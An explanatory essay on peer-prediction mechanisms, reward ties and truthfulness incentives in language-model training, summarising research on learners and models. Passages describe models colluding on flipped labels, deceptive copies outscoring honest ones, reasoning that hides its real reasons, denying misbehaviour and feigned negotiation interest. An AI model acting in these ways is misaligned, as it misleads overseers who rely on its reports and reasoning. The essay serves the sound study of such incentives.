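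Their first result is that, for any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, agents using some no-regret learning algorithms never converge to truthful reporting. Under correlated agreement, for example, if both agents always report 1, neither has regret, because no alternative would have earned more against a partner whose report never changes. The general proof constructs sequences of reports that ignore the signals and still leave neither agent with regret.

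The second result is positive but covers a narrower class of learners. It concerns correlated agreement with two signals, which must be independent from round to round. Every combination of signals must be possible, and each kind of agreement must be more likely than each kind of disagreement. After every round, each agent learns what all four options would have earned, and it chooses its next option using only the accumulated totals. The rule for choosing must meet these conditions:

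- It stays the same in every round and treats the four options alike, so options with equal totals get equal probabilities.
- It never gives a higher probability to an option with a lower total.
- As one option's lead grows, the probability of choosing any other option shrinks to zero, fast enough that its sum over all possible leads is finite.

Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate meets all of these requirements. The original 2022 version did not require a finite sum; a later revision added that condition after Sergey Alexeev found a gap in the proof. Without it, the probability of the winning option still tends to 1, but an agent might never completely stop choosing other options.

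In the proof, the total for always saying 1 stays between −1 and 1, because each round's payment is the change in whether Bob's latest report was 1, and these changes mostly cancel. The same holds for always saying 0. The totals for truthfulness and flipping always add up to zero. Therefore, the better of these two is never behind a constant report, and each agent chooses it with probability at least 1/4.

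The pair therefore can't settle on ignoring their signals. Alice also can't stay truthful while Bob keeps flipping, because both then lose money and their leads shrink. From any other position, there is a fixed chance that both agents soon build up a large lead for the same option. Each agent's choice then makes that option more profitable for the other, so the leads usually keep growing. If the leads shrink again, the agents get another chance, and eventually one of these attempts succeeds.

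Noise helps here. At the start, the agents give all four options equal probability, so their reports carry no information and every option has the same expected payment. Random differences between the totals break this tie, and the incentives then strengthen whichever direction the agents happen to share.

That direction can be the wrong one. Feng and colleagues count it as success if both agents always flip, since flipping every report by both agents leaves the payments unchanged. No mechanism can distinguish this from truthful reporting using the reports alone. If the designer knows that one signal is more common, she can tell whether the agents are flipping and reverse their reports. In the essay example, both signals are equally common, so she cannot do this. By symmetry, half of all runs end with both agents lying about every essay. To detect this, the designer needs some essays whose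 quality she knows.

A trained model usually doesn't meet the first condition, because it rarely starts with equal probabilities for all options. A language model that already tends to answer truthfully is more likely to end up truthful than flipping, while one that calls almost every essay good starts near the uninformative equilibrium. The theorem covers neither case. The paper's simulations don't settle the matter either. According to the paper's own revision, the simulated signals did not meet the theorem's assumption about agreement, and the measure of convergence also counted runs that ended with uninformative reports.

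### Simulations with peer grading data

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, asked how often a whole population of learners would become truthful. They used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses to build statistical models of 104 grading questions, each with two to five possible grades. For each question and mechanism, they started the replicator dynamics from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how many ended with everyone truthful.

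Paying for simple agreement did badly. In one example, the population could converge to always giving the same grade even when at least half of it started out truthful. Correlated agreement was among the most reliable mechanisms. With two possible grades, it led to truthfulness from every starting mixture of truthful and constant reports.

Truthfulness can spread very slowly at first, however, because its reward is proportional to the share of agents who are already truthful. In the essay example, if a share x is truthful and the rest always give the same grade, the replicator dynamics are x′ = 0.3x²(1 − x). The truthful share takes 34 units of time to grow from 10% to 50%, and 342 to grow from 1% to 50%. If truthfulness had a constant advantage of 0.3, these times would be 7 and 15.

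Two modelling choices also favoured truthful reporting. The researchers left out strategies that swap the names of the grades, such as flipping, because they considered them unnatural. They also subtracted a tiny amount from the payoff of every strategy that used the signal untruthfully, so that agents would break ties in favour of the truth. They reasoned that an agent who has already read the essay will find it simplest to report what she thinks.

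The added cost changed at least one result. In a world with three grades, seeing either a 0 or a 1 makes it more likely that a peer saw each of those grades. Correlated agreement then pays the same for reporting either one, so an agent that reports 0 for both loses nothing. The population became fully truthful only because of the cost. Without it, a learned policy that initially tended to merge the two grades could keep doing so.

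Experiments with people have had mixed results. Shnayder and colleagues cite one in which online workers coordinated on uninformative reports under some peer-prediction mechanisms, and another in which simple payments encouraged effort and workers did not seem to coordinate this way. The second experiment allowed many possible reports, which may have made coordination harder.

### Language models that judge each other's labels

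*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies determinant-based rewards to language models. A generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions. Three discriminators (another copy of that model and two DeepSeek models of similar size) label each answer correct or incorrect. Each discriminator's reward depends on how its labels relate to the others', and an update similar to multiplicative weights shifts its label probabilities towards higher rewards. The process runs for ten iterations on eight questions at a time, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

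The table compares its accuracy with the best of four alternatives, which also use majority votes. One of the four rewards agreement between a generator and a discriminator.

| Test | Best alternative | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
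| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The guarantee is weak because the paper's definition of incentive compatibility only requires truthful reporting to be "at least as good" as the alternatives. The proof follows Kong's, so truthful reporting is strictly better only when an informative peer is truthful, and even then it ties with flipping every label.

The discriminators have more than one equilibrium. If they all flip their labels, or all ignore the answers, none of them can gain by changing alone. A separate theorem states that they converge to a unique truthful equilibrium, but it excludes these cases by assuming that every policy stays near a truthful reference policy. It also assumes that the payment is a concave function of the policy in that region. But if a discriminator uses the same strategy on every question, as the truthfulness proof requires, its expected payment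 is convex, because it is the square of a linear function.

The method changes label probabilities for particular questions and does not change the models' weights, so no model became more truthful through training. It is also unclear whether the models became more truthful in the mechanism-design sense of reporting their own judgement. On MMLU, the three discriminators' individual accuracies rose from 62.7%, 42.4% and 46.2% to between 68.2% and 69.0%, probably because the models moved towards their peers' judgements. That is useful when the peers are mostly right. The experiments include no comparison in which the same discriminators are rewarded for simple agreement.

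### Training a model on peer-prediction scores

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did train a model. Several participant models answer the same question, and a small model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. If the expert reads answer A and then predicts answer B, the author of A earns

log P(B | A) − log P(B).

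An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what other participants wrote. In the essay example, a truthful report to an expert who knows the probabilities scores 0.19 on average, and a flipped report scores −0.64 because it misleads the expert about Bob. If Bob ignores the essay and the expert knows this, every report scores zero.

For the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To restore it, they collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive, and had SmolLM-135M, an expert about 60 times smaller than those copies, score them. They then trained the fine-tuned model by DPO on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and the researchers used the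 correct answers only to measure accuracy.

The model became more truthful, recovering most of its lost accuracy. It recovered more than models trained on a language-model judge's direct quality ratings, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. However, the same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that had not been made deceptive. The experiment shows that peer prediction can undo a large, deliberately induced loss of truthfulness, but not that it makes a typical model more truthful.

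The theoretical guarantee is weak here too. When all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related, truthful answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected reward. Lying lowers an agent's expected reward by the KL divergence between the expert's predictions after the true answer and after the false one, which is zero if both answers lead to the same predictions.

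When beliefs differ, the guarantee is only approximate, so an agent may gain up to ε by lying. The guarantee also requires many agents. If the two constants that measure variation in beliefs are both 1, there are four possible answers, and ε is 0.1, it needs about 1,500 participants and about 1,500 experts to hold with 95% probability. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

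The training also did not test the equilibrium. The scored answers came from fixed models, three quarters of them honest, so the participants did not adapt to one another. The result depends on whether the scores rank truthful answers above deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues measured this separately by giving two copies of a model opposite instructions. The table shows some of the results.

| Expert | Participants | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
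|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80% |
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-7B | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44% |

Small experts often did better than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the likely answer alone, whereas a weak one relies on the participant's answer and so is misled more when that answer is false. Better results from small experts would be a major advantage for supervising models stronger than any trusted judge. But the scores' correlation with accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

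The number of deceptive participants also affects the scores. With four Llama participants and Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three scored better. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, a participant that switched from honesty to deception scored lower on average, even when most of the others were deceptive. The theorems consider only one agent deviating at a time, so they don't rule out several deceptive agents outscoring honest ones, as happened with Mistral-7B. This is a serious risk for a developer who uses copies of one model as each other's peers, because a deceptive habit learned in training would probably appear in all the copies at once.

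## What language models do with the parts of an answer the reward ignores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, rather than other agents, to check a language model's final answer, and it typically scores nothing else. But the model usually writes more than the answer. It may also write pages of reasoning, choose a language to reason in and say how confident it is. Two outputs with the same final answer get the same reward, however much these other parts differ. Sometimes the unscored parts don't affect the chance that the final answer is correct, so the reward creates no incentive to write them one way or another. In other cases, they slightly change that chance, which creates a small incentive that nobody intended.

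### Stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of them, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

One version of the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers asked for its confidence only when they tested it, never during training, so no level of stated confidence could earn more reward than another.

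Another version had to state a confidence q with each answer and paid the Brier penalty for it. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the model's average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. With a reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.6 in both cases.

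The table shows results on HotpotQA and the average over six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
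| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The fall in calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 under the correctness reward probably doesn't reflect better calibration. A model that was 100% confident in every answer and right 63% of the time would have a calibration error and an average Brier penalty of 0.37, and its confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The trained model matches this on all three measures. Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA because its accuracy rose a little closer to its confidence. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose.

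The untrained model's figures imply an average stated confidence of at most 93%, so confidence seems to have risen during training even though the reward didn't depend on it. Part of the rise may be because the researchers asked the trained and untrained models for their confidence in different ways. The model was already overconfident before training, and the correctness reward didn't fix this.

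The Brier term greatly reduced calibration error and barely changed accuracy. Training on mathematics problems gave a similar result. Calibration error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it, while accuracy was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it. Prompting alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34.

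Not every strictly proper score would work here. With the logarithmic score, a model that honestly reports a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of about −0.23, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score such as Brier's avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

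### The language of reasoning

DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding it for correct answers and for following a set format. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but that it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this reward. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward and stayed stable with it. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. The drop in coding suggests that the languages were not exactly tied, since favoring one should not lower accuracy if all of them work equally well.

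In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the stage of training at which models begin to mix languages. They gave related models Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems and counted the answers that switched language at least once.

| Model | Latest stage of training | Answers with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
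| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for correct answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B (later version) | Rewards for correct answers | 29.2% |

The researchers also examined a smaller model at several points in its training. Language mixing increased as training went on, and within the groups of answers that GRPO compares, the mixed-language answers earned higher rewards on average. GRPO therefore made mixing more common, and would have done so even if mixing didn't itself improve the answers, because the update depends only on which answers earned more.

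To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from producing any English in response to Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The incentive therefore seems to favour mixing on some questions and a single language on others.

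The 5.6-point fall probably overstates what mixing contributes, because the restriction interrupts a model that had learned to rely on English words. DeepSeek's model, which learned to use one language during training, did about as well in mathematics as the model that mixed languages. However, in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of 15 languages and found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script notably improved accuracy.

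Even a tiny advantage can matter in a long training run. DeepSeek used a KL penalty with β = 0.001. Under the optimal policy for such a penalty, a type of answer that is correct one percentage point more often has its odds multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training may not reach that optimum, but a penalty this weak does little to keep a model in its original language if another language works slightly better.

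DeepSeek's language reward also penalizes brief switches only slightly. In the tests by Li and colleagues, R1 switched language in 27.1% of its answers to Chinese prompts, but only 0.38% of its text was in another language. A switch of that size would lower the reward by about 0.004, so it would increase the expected reward overall if it raised the chance of a correct answer by even half a percentage point.

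Cruder language rewards leave more of the response unconstrained. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines models that earn a reward if an automatic detector classifies the whole response as in the target language. They earn a second reward for reasoning that a stronger model judges to be good. One trained model used just enough of the target language to pass the detector and otherwise used a lot of English and Chinese. Every response that passed earned the same language reward, and the second reward favoured the languages in which the model reasoned best.

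### Language drift between agents

Researchers saw models depart from ordinary language well before reasoning models existed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Each agent first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised against another agent. Its reward was the value of the items it received, so the wording of its messages affected the reward only through the resulting deal.

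When both agents learned at once, their messages diverged from human language. Two agents that can adapt to each other can get as much reward from a private code as from English. Lewis and colleagues fixed this by training only one agent and leaving its partner unchanged. The partner had learned from human conversations, so messages it couldn't understand were likely to lead to worse deals. They also made one update to imitate human messages after every four updates for reward.

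With these measures, the language changed little. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on human messages. Some of that rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

The agents also learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "concede" it. This trick could win a better deal, so the reward favoured it, whereas the choice between English and a private code made no difference to the reward.

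*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested ways to preserve both the grammar and the meaning of intermediate messages in a translation game where agents were rewarded only for the final result. A bonus for text to which a language model assigned high probability kept the grammar closer to normal, but not the meaning. Training the agents to connect their words with images preserved both best and gave the best results on the task.

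In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), Lu, Singhal and colleagues repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and then trained the original to imitate samples of the copy's messages. This reduced language drift and improved task performance.

Language can drift in a single reasoning model too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning can change a model's language only by a bounded amount, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no such bound. In experiments on tasks that were new to the model, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised fine-tuning. Copies of the same model trained on the same task with different random seeds became less able to understand one another's text.

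One would expect those differences between seeds from a tie in reward, since a fixed advantage for one style of writing would tend to push every run the same way. But the paper also proves that a limit on language drift limits the expected reward, and concludes that developers must accept more drift if they want better models. The theorem shows that a strict enough limit can exclude the best policy, but not that all the drift in a real training run increases the reward. A developer may be able to prevent some of it without reducing the reward.

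### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Under a reward for correct answers, sound reasoning and nonsense score the same if they lead to the same answer. *FaithRL* (2026) points out that training then reinforces flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and discourages sound reasoning that ends in a mistake. This is a problem for developers who hope to read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached its answer.

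Even when the reward ignores the reasoning, sound reasoning gets a higher reward on average if it makes correct answers more likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning does so 60% of the time, their average rewards differ by 0.3. The average rewards are equal when the model can answer equally well whatever its reasoning contains.

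Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happens to reasoning in both situations. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzles and other tasks, and used two measures:

- Causal importance: the researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. The score is high if the model's probability of giving its final answer changes a lot when part of the reasoning is missing.
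- Sufficiency: the researchers deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model. The score is 1 if that model reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training, and sufficiency fell on 17. To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained other models to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores ended up low, these models did better than the reasoning models by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning models did better by 18 points. Reasoning therefore tended to lose its connection with the answer on tasks where it didn't help.

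The starting policy also mattered, as it does in other ties. Tasks with clear reasoning at the start of training tended to have clear reasoning at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.62 for sufficiency and 0.40 for causal importance.

Adding either measure to the reward raised both scores and left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the tie was close to exact. But in another experiment, better reasoning raised accuracy. For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first had the model imitate reasoning written by o3-mini, a stronger model, and then trained it for correct answers as before. Without the examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30%. With larger numbers of examples, it reached 50% to 63%, and causal importance rose from about 0.05 to 0.4.

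Part of this gain may come from knowledge of how to solve the puzzles, which the stronger model's examples supplied. Still, the gain shows that the apparent tie held only among the kinds of reasoning the model already produced. A better kind would have earned more reward, but the model rarely or never tried it, so training could not reinforce it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) had less success with a reward for faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how the model decides. The reward measured how much the model's behaviour changed when the researchers altered its reasoning, and it brought no measurable improvement. Most of the change came from the format of the reasoning rather than its content. A model could therefore earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content, so this reward also had a tie, between useful reasoning and filler.

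A model could also score well on sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version of the measure that removes paraphrases of the question. Scores still improved on the stricter version.

### Whether the reasoning gives the real reasons

A model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning leaves out something important. Researchers often test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". When the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

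In 2025, Anthropic used hints to study how a model's faithfulness changes with more training on rewards for correct answers. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off well short of complete. This fits a reward that favours honest reasoning only as a side effect. A model that learns to use its reasoning on difficult problems may write down more of what affects its answers. But mentioning a hint earns no extra reward, so there is no reason for the improvement to continue until the model mentions every hint it uses.

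More recent results are less encouraging. *RFEval* (2026) compared differently trained versions of MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B and found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. Some models corrected errors in their reasoning without stating the correction, so the final answer was right but didn't follow from the text before it.

Scoring the reasoning directly can be worse than leaving it unscored. A reward model, trained to predict human ratings, scores only the text, not the computation that produced the answer. The same survey reports that reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Models trained only on correct answers did better on the narrow test of whether models mention hints than models whose reasoning had been scored this way. A developer who breaks the tie by rewarding convincing explanations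 may therefore create an incentive to leave out the real reason when it is unconvincing.

### Rewarding honesty separately

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method in which the model follows its main answer with a second output, called a confession, that reports any misbehaviour. The confession earns a reward for honesty alone, and admitting to misbehaviour doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer. In an essay that Willison (2026) quotes, the OpenAI researchers Boaz Barak, Gabriel Wu, Jeremy Chen and Manas Joglekar compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained.

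Rewarding a model's confession separately from its task performance removes the penalty for confessing. Suppose a model cheats on a task and earns 1 if the grader doesn't find out. With a single reward, it loses that 1 if it confesses, or if it denies cheating and a judge catches the lie, which happens with 20% of false denials. With separate rewards, it keeps the 1 when it confesses and earns another 1 if the judge accepts the confession as honest.

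| Reward | Cheats and confesses | Cheats and denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward for the whole output | 0 | 0.8 |
| Separate rewards for task and honesty | 2 | 1.8 |

Under a single reward, denial is strictly better for the model. Separate rewards make confession better by 0.2, which is the judge's chance of catching a false denial. If the judge could never catch one, confession and denial would tie, and the model's choice would depend on its existing habits.

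In this example, the model earns as much for cheating as it did before, so the confession reward gives it no reason to stop. But developers can find out about the cheating from its confessions.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's method had a low rate of false negatives, which are cases where a model misbehaves and doesn't admit it. It also describes related work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit to hidden objectives, which the training had not covered. Both results suggest that a model's honesty about its own behaviour can extend beyond the cases a judge scores, although a model can't admit to a mistake it hasn't noticed.

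The same parameters produce the answer and the confession, so training one may change the other even if their rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that developers switch off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter therefore can't change the main answer.

### When guessing earns more than admitting ignorance

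In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a failure that resembles overconfidence but has a different cause. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average, so guessing is strictly better than saying "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

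A correctness reward is the same whether a model states 60% or 100% confidence in a given answer, but it discourages the model from withholding an answer. Although Damani and colleagues mention both problems in the same passage, the first is a tie and the second is a wrong incentive, and they need different remedies.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. For thresholds of 50% and 75%, the penalties are 1 and 3. (The paper gives the second penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

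| Chance that the guess is correct | No penalty | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Saying "I don't know" earns 0 in every column, so it is the best choice wherever the number is negative.

The incentive to guess can be very weak on an individual question. If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, a random date is correct about once in 365 attempts, so guessing earns only about 0.003 more reward on average than not answering. Under GRPO with 16 guesses per question, all 16 would be wrong about 96% of the time, and the update would then be zero. Whether a model guesses on such questions probably depends mostly on what it learned elsewhere. If guessing often earns reward on questions where the model has partial knowledge, the habit can carry over to questions where it has none.

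### How to tell a tie from a small incentive

The easiest way to check whether a reward ignores a behaviour is to read the reward formula and see whether the behaviour can affect the result. Confidence that the model never states during training can't affect it. The formula for R1-Zero's reward doesn't include the language the model reasons in either, but that language can still affect the reward by changing the answer.

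In such cases, a developer can compare the average reward of outputs that show the behaviour with that of outputs that don't, using the same prompts, as Li and colleagues did for mixed languages. Small differences are hard to detect this way. If both kinds of answer are correct about 70% of the time, a difference of one percentage point is twice its standard error only with about 17,000 independent answers of each kind.

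Training can respond to differences that a normal test would miss. R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million sampled answers, but when two models each answer 500 test problems once, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if their errors are independent. "Comparable" accuracy on such a test therefore doesn't establish that the models' behaviours earned equal reward during training.

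Repeating the training with different random seeds also helps identify why a behaviour changed. If it changes in different directions, random drift is a likely cause. If it always changes in the same direction, the cause could be a small incentive or an implicit bias, as with the CoinRun agents that always went right. Telling these two apart requires comparing rewards. A single pair of runs is not enough. In *Why2Speak*, three runs with the same accuracy reward differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did.

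The distinction determines how large a correction has to be. When two behaviours tie exactly, a reward for the honest one only has to be large enough for the model to learn from, but when the reward favours the dishonest one, the correction has to outweigh that advantage. For example, if a test gave 0.1 points for "I don't know", a model would still do better to guess whenever it had more than a 10% chance of being right.

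## Making truthfulness strictly better, and what it costs

A designer can break a tie between truth and lying by adding a component in which the truth always earns more. If lying never earns more than the truth in the original mechanism, even a tiny share of this component makes the whole mechanism strictly incentive compatible. The size of the share determines how fast a learner becomes truthful and how much the designer gives up.

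### A lottery in which every misreport costs something

Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1. The seller picks one by coin flip and draws a random price between 0 and 1. If that bidder bids at least the price, it buys the item at that price. Otherwise, nobody gets the item.

A bid of b wins with probability b/2 and pays b²/4 on average. The expected payoff of a bidder with value v is therefore

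vb/2 − b²/4 = v²/4 − (v − b)²/4.

Bidding b instead of the true value v lowers the bidder's expected payoff by (v − b)²/4 no matter what the rival bids, because the random price sometimes falls between b and v. In an ordinary second-price auction, only variation in the rival's bids can make every misreport lower the expected payoff.

Aggarwal and colleagues use this lottery and prove that no truthful auction for two bidders can have a much larger margin. If bids run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a bidder's chance of winning rises by at most 1 in total across the ten steps, so at least one step raises it by no more than 0.1. Misreporting by that step lowers the bidder's expected payoff by at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The lottery's margin with the same steps is 0.1²/4 = 0.0025. Halving the step size divides both this margin and the 0.01 limit by four.

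With truthful bidders who value the item at 1 and 0.5, the lottery leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time and gives it to the lower-value bidder another quarter. Average revenue is 0.31, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. The seller can reduce these losses by running the lottery in only a random 1% of rounds and a second-price auction in the rest, without telling the bidders in advance which rounds are lotteries. Average revenue under truthful bidding is then 0.498.

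The table shows how the mixture affects a bidder with value 0.5 who always loses the second-price rounds and learns by multiplicative weights with a rate of 0.01.

| Bid | Loss in the lottery | Average loss at 1% weight | Rounds to shift the odds towards truth by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 4 million |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.000625 | 160,000 |

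After four million rounds, a bidder that started with equal weights is still only 2.7 times as likely to bid 0.5 as 0.4. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 18 million rounds. Revenue recovers sooner, because the lowest bids reduce the bidder's payoff the most and so disappear first. After one million rounds, the bidder is truthful only 44% of the time, but its average bid has risen from 0.25 to 0.42.

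### How large the margin has to be

Those figures assume that the learner receives exact expected payoffs. If the measured difference between two bids' payoffs instead has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each round, the advantage of 0.000025 per round takes (0.5/0.000025)² = 400 million rounds to add up to one standard deviation of the accumulated noise. Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because it scales the advantage and the noise equally.

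The learning rate also affects how much reward a policy-gradient learner loses by choosing the worse action. *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studies two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. If the learning rate is slightly below the margin, the total loss grows only logarithmically with training time T. Above the margin, it can grow much faster, roughly as √T at twice the margin and as T^0.9 at ten times. In the paper's simulations, most runs either converged to the better action or kept choosing it too rarely until the end, so an average over runs can hide complete failures.

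The same researchers show that the limit on the learning rate is roughly the margin divided by the average squared reward, so less noisy rewards allow a higher rate. For the losing bidder, this ratio is about 0.12 at any lottery weight, since running the lottery less often shrinks the margin and the average squared reward by the same factor. A rate of 0.01 is therefore safe, though slow. But if some other part of the reward has an average square of 0.25, the limit falls to 0.0001.

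With more than two actions, the learning rate may have to be much lower. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* explains why, using two nearly equal actions among many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, the two good ones gain it, but not evenly. Unless the learning rate is very small, one of them gets almost all the probability by chance before their small difference in reward can matter. If that is the slightly worse action, the policy then rarely samples the better one. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves that, for ordinary step-by-step training, a rate on the order of the smallest margin squared, divided by the product of the largest margin and the logarithm of the training time, is low enough.

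The margin also has to exceed any disadvantage of honesty that the mechanism leaves out. *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes that a person may lie in a truthful mechanism to protect her privacy, because the benefit of honesty can be small or zero. For a language model, a small penalty on long answers could likewise favor lying if true answers are longer.

### Strict auctions for learning bidders

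Aggarwal and colleagues prove that mean-based learners converge to truthful bidding in any fixed, strictly incentive-compatible auction as training gets longer. Unlike the convergence result for deterministic auctions, this one doesn't depend on which bidder learns faster. If the margin is γ, every false bid earns at least γ less than the truthful one each round, whatever the rivals do, so the total gap eventually grows large enough for a mean-based learner to abandon that bid.

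They also show how to turn any truthful auction into a nearby strict one by mixing in a strict auction, as in the 1% example. The required weight shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, so in the limit the winning probabilities and payments match those of the original auction. The seller can thus recover nearly all the revenue rational bidders would have paid, which a second-price auction with a reserve price can't do with these learners. Users also gain almost nothing by lying to their own bidding agents.

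However, the limit can take a long time to approach. The next table gives the lottery weight needed to reach odds of 100 to 1 against the nearest underbid, with bids on a grid of tenths and a learning rate of 1/√T.

| Number of rounds T | Lottery weight needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 100 million | 18% |
| 10 billion | 1.8% |
| 1 trillion | 0.18% |

A seller who has to use one auction throughout must trade faster learning against the revenue lost to the lottery. With a lottery weight of q, learning takes on the order of √T/q rounds, each of which loses some revenue. Afterwards, the lottery loses an amount proportional to q in every round, or about qT in total. The combined loss is smallest, at about T^(3/4), when q is about T^(−1/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no fixed truthful auction has a better rate, even if the higher-value bidder is truthful from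 the start.

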